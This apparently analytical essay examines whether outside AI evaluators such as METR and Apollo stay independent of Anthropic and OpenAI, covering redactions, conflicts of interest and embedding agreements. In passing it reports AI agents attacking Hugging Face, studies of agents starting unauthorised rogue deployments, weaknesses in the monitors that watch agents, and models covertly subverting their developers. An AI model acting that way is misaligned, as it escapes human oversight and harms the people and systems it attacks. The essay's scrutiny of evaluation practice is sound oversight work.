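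Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. On that timeline, the investigator was not assessing her husband's company, but she could still have had a conflict of interest if he and the foundation were already discussing the appointment.

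### What METR's conflict policy leaves open

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is broader than the question in AEF-1. It requires METR to record the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. METR must then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read this record would have materially less trust in the result. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

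This test would cover a job offer, a recent employer or a spouse on a board. But METR applies the test to itself, so its staff have to imagine how a stranger would react to friendships that seem normal to them. In the experiments on auditors, people with a stake were poor judges of their own bias.

The test also covers individuals. METR can take an employee off an assessment because of her shares, but whoever replaces her will still work for an organisation that needs Anthropic's cooperation. Disclosure is the only remedy left for that dependence, and as the experiment with jars of coins showed, readers may not discount an assessment enough when a conflict is disclosed.

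### Other business with the same developer

Some AI evaluators also have other business with the companies they assess, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products to other businesses, while Faculty, which Accenture owns, assesses Anthropic's models. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. Faculty's evaluators may never meet the people who handle the promotional work, but both groups work for Accenture, which would not want to lose that business.

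Apollo is developing tools for monitoring AI agents, and says its first customers will be companies at the frontier of building or using them. Its assessment for OpenAI includes whether the company would detect a model working against it. Apollo might be lenient to win OpenAI as a customer. It might equally be harsh, because a report that existing monitoring is inadequate would be good publicity for its own tools. Its published rules on grants and investments do not mention product sales.

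METR sells no such products, but it has advised developers. According to a biography published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, METR employee Michael Chen advised leading developers on how to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and helped to review a developer's risk report. METR may therefore assess a company that has followed METR's recommendations.

An evaluator's second business can bias its evaluations even when everyone is honest. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each standing in for a company that does both. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two new models on about 800 questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its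 own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39% of the time.

Neither judge had anything to gain, so the difference came from taste. Human experts may differ less than these two judges did, or more. But a developer that buys training data from the company that ranks it may score better simply because its model has learned to answer the way the judges like.

### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

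An earlier dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI released it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had supported it. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the problems.

Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's role. TechCrunch reported in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI could also see many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. In *bruce's shortform*, the forum user bruce asked what Epoch had done to get a stronger commitment before signing the contract. Epoch planned to keep a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see, but the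 set wasn't ready.

The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had trained on the problems or that the score was wrong. But outsiders had no reason to ask about either until Epoch AI disclosed the arrangement. In *Support us*, Epoch now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. It also discloses that it invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

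### Do evaluators gain from finding danger?

All these ties give evaluators reasons to go easy on developers, but critics also accuse them of exaggerating danger because alarm brings them attention, donations and work. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that journalists and social media reward frightening results, and that a 1% chance of bad behaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% chance. He also points out that many evaluators share funders with the groups that lobby for laws requiring evaluations. Bass goes further and describes a system that promotes both the problem and its solution to the public.

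The events of 2026 are as consistent with an innocent explanation as with this charge. Demand for evaluators rose sharply after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but a serious incident would increase demand even if evaluators had no part in causing it, just as a big fire creates more work for fire inspectors.

Evaluators do report reassuring findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not cheating on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. He would have had no reason to volunteer this if evaluators benefited only from raising alarm.

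The pressures towards leniency and alarm need not cancel out, because they can affect different parts of a report. Leicht observes that developers often benefit from frightening results about what a model can do. A model that can break into a bank's network is dangerous, but also evidently very good at programming. Developers gain much less from a finding that they ignored a warning or that their safeguards don't work. An evaluator could therefore please donors, journalists and the developer by exaggerating the model's power and saying little about how the company manages it.

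That is a prediction, and some of METR's work counts against it. In March and October 2026, METR published reports on new weaknesses it had found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. But both companies had given METR access to look for this kind of weakness, and could fix what it found. A finding about a decision by senior managers would be a harder test.

Researchers could compare AI evaluators' verdicts with their detailed findings, as Judith Kelley did for election observers, but many evaluators describe what a model did without saying whether the developer should release it. Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, from the evaluator or someone else, and make clear whether the danger lies in the current model or in later ones. Outsiders could then count the false alarms and the times an evaluator approved a model that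 went on to cause harm.

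## Have AI companies changed what evaluators report?

A developer can affect an evaluator's report in four ways. Suppose the silo inspector finds five millimetres of dust where the limit is three. She might pass the silo anyway, which changes the conclusion. She might fail it but leave out her readings, so the insurer has to take her word for it. She might fail it but soften the wording, calling the walkways "a little dusty". Or the owner might see her gauge and send her home before she writes anything. The insurer would notice the missing readings straight away but might never learn about the cancelled visit.

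In 2026, METR attached to its reports unusually frank notes about its dealings with AI companies. These notes and a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI make up most of the public evidence on whether developers have changed what evaluators report. METR was describing its own conduct, so the notes are weaker evidence about any pressures it didn't notice.

### The pilot with four companies

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the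 public report.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, although some earlier arrangements had given developers that right. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes after their comments. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop. There is no sign that any company changed this conclusion.

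The companies had more control over the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because, it said, it needed good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it avoided inviting comparisons between them, though a regulator deciding which company to look at first would want such comparisons.

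METR also wrote that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A commenter on the summary took this to mean METR had held back to protect its relationships, and added that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

That goes further than what METR wrote. A careful evaluator with nothing to lose would leave out weak and irrelevant claims too, so the omissions are not evidence of capture if that was the only reason for them. But METR gave this reason in a paragraph about how its relationships had affected its work. If METR held flattering claims to the same standard, it was just editing, but if it was stricter with unflattering ones, the report as a whole favoured the companies, even if METR could defend every cut. The World Bank's selective corrections to China's score had a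 similar effect. METR could check its drafts for this, but outsiders can't.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees, and a Redwood Research employee working for METR under contract, to study what the agents had done. The three investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access for the work.

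The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them for another two days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned.

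The last visit corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the group's work. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the public report might have repeated the mistake, and few people outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

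OpenAI was still investigating the attack and its understanding kept changing, which is an innocent explanation for the late transcripts. It also kept inviting people back to read more of them, which a company trying to hide transcripts would be unlikely to do. But the investigators had no power to demand the missing transcripts and depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide them.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. Following a narrow mandate is not evidence that the investigators were captured, but these limits kept the report focused on the agents and away from how OpenAI's managers had handled the crisis.

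The published version also left out some evidence. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty of these quotations to be published, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. A paraphrase can convey what an agent was planning, but readers may need the exact words to judge whether it understood that it was doing wrong.

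OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many such changes improve a report, but a change of emphasis can also make an embarrassing finding less prominent. Only someone with both drafts could tell which kind of change OpenAI had obtained.

In a footnote, the investigators said they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This concern had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their substantive claims. Their disclosure nearly answers the test for capture, since they would presumably have made some of those calls differently without this concern. They didn't say which ones or how much those calls mattered.

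The worry was partly for the public, which would also lose if the next company kept an incident to itself. Ban Ki-moon reasoned similarly when he removed the Saudi-led coalition from the UN's list to protect aid for other children. His change was much larger because it reversed a published finding, but in both cases a sincere concern for others made the document less candid.

One of the investigators was blunter than the report in a personal post that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. The difference is only weak evidence that METR softened the report, because people usually write more vividly on their own blogs and the report had to answer specific questions about what the agents did.

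The report still contained findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. But OpenAI had already presented the incident at a security conference, so the findings probably harmed it less than they would have if the report had been the first public account. A better test would be an incident that the public doesn't yet know about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

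OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak in October 2026. They linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees or to outsiders, according to CNBC. OpenAI replied that working closely with independent safety organisations remained core to its safety work.

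Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. One test of Balesni and Korbak's explanation is how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information when no evaluator was involved. If OpenAI dismissed them too, contact with evaluators was probably not the reason. If it only warned them, Balesni and Korbak would have a much stronger case. Only OpenAI is likely to have the records for this comparison.

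The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever account of them is right. An employee who has heard both may not know which conversations with an evaluator are safe. To protect her job, she might reasonably answer direct questions truthfully but volunteer nothing.

Evaluators can tell readers when a company has redacted part of a report, but they can't describe a warning that an engineer decided not to pass on. The report might then be wrong even if the evaluator asked every question it could think of and reported every answer. The company would have reduced what any evaluator could learn, whether it meant to or not. That would not be capture of the evaluator, because one with no ties to OpenAI would have heard the same answers.

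No one has identified a report that changed because of the dismissals. METR had finished its Hugging Face inquiry more than a month before them. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, so those assessors are the most likely to find out how freely its employees will talk.

### Redactions at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). It then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages.

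Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR told readers that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

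METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can examine part of the evidence, an index of benchmark results. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, although other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

They have much less evidence about the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but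 said that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. Outside criticism would have been especially useful on this point.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to move faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

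The argument about rivals is serious. If AI progress is becoming dangerously fast, information about how to speed it up is dangerous too, and an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic might also have kept it secret. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which gave it a strong commercial reason to protect the same information. Readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction, or whether Anthropic would have allowed some of the evidence to be published if safety had been its only concern.

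A person familiar with earlier dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge risk. The overlap is unusually large for research acceleration, because outsiders would need to know what makes Anthropic's research faster to predict whether the acceleration will continue, and that same information is valuable to its competitors.

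The test for capture therefore gives a different result here than for the Hugging Face report. METR left out the evidence because its agreement let Anthropic remove it, and METR said so at the top of its report. It also complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Anthropic could still have biased the report by removing more of the unfavourable evidence than of the favourable. METR's staff had read both versions and could have noticed this, but readers have to trust that they would have objected.

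Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from a different METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. They said that none of their conclusions had changed after the company's comments, and that most of the edits were minor changes to wording and clarity. But they had seen far less than the team that spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, so Anthropic had less to redact. A report may have no redactions because the company was open with the public, or because it showed the evaluator very little.

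### Anthropic's warning threshold

The more awkward finding for Anthropic concerned its August Risk Report. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's rate of research progress. According to Rodriguez, it planned to have made its models harder to steal by then and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

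*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

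METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In this case Anthropic had chosen the softer wording, and METR found out because it could read both versions. Anthropic could have redacted anything that came from the private version, so it presumably chose to leave the comparison in.

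METR may have been cautious in its own wording too. In a post quoted by Thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This sounds stronger than METR's "plausibly", but she was writing about Anthropic's position in November, while METR's review covered the models of 15 July. Both statements could be right without METR having softened anything.

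### Can a critical report still hold something back?

METR had criticised Anthropic before beginning the eleven-week assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

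Findings like these are hard to reconcile with full capture. If a fully captured evaluator would publish a finding this critical one time in twenty, and a completely free evaluator would do so eight times in twenty, then a reader who sees such a finding should multiply by eight the odds that the evaluator is free rather than fully captured.

Another evaluator might always tell the truth about its main conclusions but hold back on emphasis, minor claims and arguments over redactions. If it published the critical finding seven times in twenty, seeing that finding would shift the odds toward the free evaluator by only eight to seven, which is almost no evidence about which evaluator wrote it. METR's descriptions of its own conduct in May and August fit this second evaluator fairly well.

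METR's disclosures are some evidence against full capture, because a captured evaluator would have little reason to tell readers that it had held back. But METR's staff, like the auditors in the experiments, may have been biased in ways they didn't notice and so couldn't disclose.

The two disclosures also describe similar pressures in different investigations, which suggests that the restraint was not a single lapse. If the restraint continues, it would fit weak capture, since the public would know less about Anthropic and OpenAI without METR.

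Some of the November results are stronger evidence against capture than others. A company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its models are improving twice as fast as before. The finding that its public risk report had understated the acceleration was harder to present as good news, because it raised doubts about the company's candour.

Anthropic's behaviour afterwards suggests that an evaluator can criticise it without losing access. After the critical review in May, it let METR carry out the long assessment, and in October it gave METR's staff desks and access similar to an employee's. The expected loss from an adverse report, V in the honesty condition, therefore looks small at Anthropic. If so, METR may be holding back more than it needs to.

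But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for independent evaluators that autumn and had singled out METR as a suitable one. Dropping METR then would have embarrassed Anthropic, which might tolerate less criticism once the public is paying less attention. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

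### Reports that never appear

These comparisons all depend on a report being available to read, and some agreements have let a company block the report. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, told readers that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. Their statement that no conclusions had changed is reassuring about that review, but readers would have had no such statement about a vetoed one.

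The pilot in early 2026 had a similar gap. A company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot and the evaluator finds a serious problem at two of them. If both leave, the public report will cover only the eight companies without a serious problem. The report may be accurate about those eight, but readers will not learn that one in five of the companies evaluated had a serious problem.

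The companies that leave are unlikely to be a random selection, because a company with embarrassing results has much more reason to leave than one with reassuring results. Bond issuers produced the same kind of bias when they published the best of several honest ratings. Comparing the evaluator's drafts of the public report with the final version might not reveal this bias, because the evaluator may never have started writing about the missing companies.

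The option to leave can also affect how METR treats the companies that stay. Until a company approved its information, METR had to consider that a difficult argument might lead the company to withdraw, along with its evidence. Accepting a redaction could easily seem better than losing a participant. METR did not say that any company threatened to leave, but the risk could have affected its decisions without a threat.

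There are reasonable arguments for allowing silent exits in a first attempt. Some of the four companies might otherwise have refused to join, and the public would have learned less. A company might also leave for an innocent reason, such as too few staff to answer METR's questions, but readers could take a public withdrawal as an admission of wrongdoing. Announcing only the number of withdrawals would give limited protection, because there are so few frontier developers that people could often guess which ones had left. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

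METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first report, so readers will be able to notice if any of them is missing from the next one and ask why. A company that has never taken part could still join and withdraw without outsiders knowing.

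## What terms would protect an embedded evaluator's independence?

A developer can veto a report or secretly withdraw from an assessment only if its agreement with the evaluator allows it. Public debate over these agreements began in autumn 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

### The pledges and the October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, according to TheZvi. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that lists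 independent evaluation among four safety measures but has no rules for how to do it.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least towards some evaluators.

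Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It kept the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

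Both replies could be true even if Reuters' sources were right. A company that doesn't approve the full text can still define "confidential" broadly enough to cover most of the evidence. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. But the sources were anonymous, and someone who wants better terms has a reason to describe the other side's demands unfavourably.

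### What do evaluators ask for?

On 18 September, researchers and evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October, more than 200 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories set five conditions.

Evaluators should have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Each developer should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its employees. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding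 should continue even if they annoy the developer. They should have the same access as the developer's senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a developer's board. This could make redaction less harmful, because the directors could still read an alarming passage that the developer had removed from a public report. Peacekeeping missions can similarly tell the Security Council in private what they can't say in public. But access to the board would help little if the directors had already decided to accept the risk.

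Several signatories work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They would benefit from secure funding and better access, so their support for those conditions is only weak evidence that they are necessary. The ban on other business with developers would less obviously benefit them, because it would cost some evaluators money. It would probably exclude Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because Accenture promotes Anthropic's products. It might also exclude Apollo if developers started buying Apollo's monitoring tools.

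The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms the industry could adopt more widely, and it lists METR's pilot with four companies among its examples of early adoption. Companies could leave that pilot silently, so either AEF-1 permits silent exits or METR did not follow all of it. The signatories acknowledge that standards for embedded evaluation need much more work.

On 14 October, METR published its own proposals. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. Mother Jones reports that, in a proposal for assessing whether a developer's AI agents might work against the developer, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the code used to train the models.

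Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by a developer, with public reports that verify or falsify each one. This would make it harder for an evaluator to please a client with vague wording, because readers could see whether each claim had held up. But a developer could offer only claims it expected to pass and leave out the most serious risks.

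### What have the companies agreed?

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. An evaluator in the middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact the report. METR, in the highest tier, has employee-level access and similar publication rights.

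Faculty's terms are unclear. Reuters reported that Anthropic had named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, but in October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. At that point, Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore applied to METR, but apparently not yet to Faculty, which Anthropic was paying.

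OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer: training did not encourage it, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

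Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

The table compares these arrangements. The contracts do not appear to be public. "Not reported" marks terms that the press coverage does not describe but that a contract may include.

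| Term | Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, middle tier | Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR, Transluce or Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the staff | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves each team member "in many cases"; not reported whether this is one | As for Apollo |
| What is off limits | Anything outside a narrow investigation | Less than in the lowest tier; details not reported | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in general, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold more for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | METR: other training runs, in the first phase. Transluce: anything OpenAI has not pre-approved. Goodfire: not reported |
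| Private interviews | Not reported | Not reported | Staff may share information freely; privacy of interviews not reported | Only with employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names; privacy not reported | Transluce: only with pre-approved researchers. METR and Goodfire: not reported |
| Who approves publication | Anthropic | The evaluator | METR | Apollo, with a special rule for employee statements | Not reported |
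| Grounds for redaction | Not reported | Not reported | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidentiality, under OpenAI's standard practice |
| Right to object publicly | Not reported | Yes | Yes, without revealing the redacted text | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI says evaluators can disclose major redactions |
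| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | METR takes none | Apollo generally charges a market price; this fee not reported | METR takes none. Transluce and Goodfire: not reported |
| Protection from retaliation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Termination | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Planned to last four months; early termination not reported | Not reported |

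### Which routes of capture do these terms block?

The developer's power to approve publication matters most for access dependence. An evaluator that needs approval has to write something the developer will accept, or its work may never appear. SecureBio also has reason to be cautious because Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic may intend to judge only whether SecureBio works competently and keeps secrets, but SecureBio could still worry that a harsh review would count against it. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing its criteria for expanding access and publication rights in advance.

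Fixed grounds for redaction also reduce access dependence, because the evaluator doesn't have to bargain over each passage with people whose cooperation it needs. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment of research acceleration. METR's narrow categories for redaction presumably did not apply to that assessment, because METR had begun it before its staff moved in. Apollo's agreement allows redaction on a broader ground, confidentiality. OpenAI may not remove evidence simply because it is unfavourable, but a developer can usually find another reason to remove a passage that embarrasses it.

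The right to object publicly is meant to deter developers from making unjustified redactions. It works only if the evaluator is willing to object, which METR was reluctant to do in its first pilot. Evaluators could avoid having to decide whether to object by always publishing the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the removed passages made the developer look better or worse overall. Because this disclosure would be routine, it would offend a developer less than a complaint.

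A fixed list of what is off limits helps in a similar way, since the evaluator can see everything else without asking for favours. Anthropic's list is short, but the entry on model architecture has an exception. According to Boero, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval if the stakes justify it. METR will therefore depend on Anthropic's goodwill for these details, even though it has a right to most other information.

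Control over staffing is partly a form of commercial dependence, because it affects individual careers. If a developer approves each member of a team, it can keep out a tough evaluator without changing anyone's report. Other evaluators may notice who gets approved and become more cautious about criticizing the developer. The developer does have a legitimate interest in keeping out someone who might steal its code. The terms could let it refuse people only on stated security grounds and allow the evaluation organization to publish the number of refusals.

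The independence of METR's team also depends on whether colleagues outside it can check its work. Boero reports that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it removes a safeguard against the team growing sympathetic to Anthropic through working closely with it. At Arthur Andersen, the accountant who objected to Enron's transactions worked outside the audit team. People outside METR's team of six cannot tell whether it has become too trusting unless they can see the evidence. One or two other METR staff, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, could review that evidence without moving into Anthropic's offices.

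Private interviews reduce an evaluator's dependence on the official account. They also protect the employee, who may have more to lose than the evaluator. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News. This is a good sign, but an employee might still want to know whether her manager could find out what she said.

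Payment terms address bribery and commercial dependence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays Faculty, and the original headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out the contradiction. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Investments on that scale could tie Accenture to Anthropic more closely than an ordinary fee would, depending on how much of Accenture's money would be wasted if the partnership ended. METR takes no fee, but it depends on Anthropic operationally, as any embedded evaluator must.

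TheZvi relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that there are limits to what Goodfire's owners will do for OpenAI's money. But they may expect a better offer later, and a harsh assessment of OpenAI might make one less likely. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so Goodfire seems closer to a consultant than an independent monitor.

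Protection from retaliation and limits on termination would block commercial and access dependence most directly, because both reduce what an evaluator loses by reporting honestly. The press coverage doesn't describe either term in any of these agreements. Without them, an evaluator could have complete control over its text and still fear the consequences of reporting honestly.

If a developer had to give six months' notice to end an agreement, and the evaluator needed two months to finish its report, the developer could not prevent the report by cutting off access, though it could still punish the evaluator for an adverse finding. The evaluator would also have four months left to investigate anything the developer had tried to stop. However, a notice period does not stop an evaluator from worrying about renewal. Apollo's pilot is planned to last four months, and Apollo has called it a first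 step towards broader access, so Apollo has a reason to keep OpenAI happy even if OpenAI cannot end the pilot early.

These terms would help protect an evaluator's freedom to report what she finds, but they would do little to stop her from favoring the developer if she has come to see its staff as friends or joined because she wanted the company to win.

### What can Apollo do with an employee's warning?

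Apollo's agreement lets it publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a system for monitoring AI agents was switched off for nine days while employees were using a new model. This would matter for Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, since nobody would have been watching for it on those days.

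Apollo could first check the monitoring logs for the gap. If nine days were empty, it could publish that finding without OpenAI's attestation, subject to redaction. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so it might have no right to see the logs if the nine days fell outside the agreed period.

Apollo could then ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI agreed, the published statement would be more credible than an anonymous engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but presumably could not repeat what the engineer had said, so readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to the third claim.

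OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement is hard to interpret because OpenAI should also refuse when the statement is false. Suppose Apollo asks about 100 statements, 80 of them true, and OpenAI refuses to confirm all 20 false ones. If it also refuses to confirm 40 true ones, two-thirds of its 60 refusals concern true statements. If it refuses to confirm only four true ones, one-sixth of its 24 refusals do. A reader who sees a single refusal cannot tell which case applies. Apollo could help by reporting how many statements it asked about and how many OpenAI confirmed.

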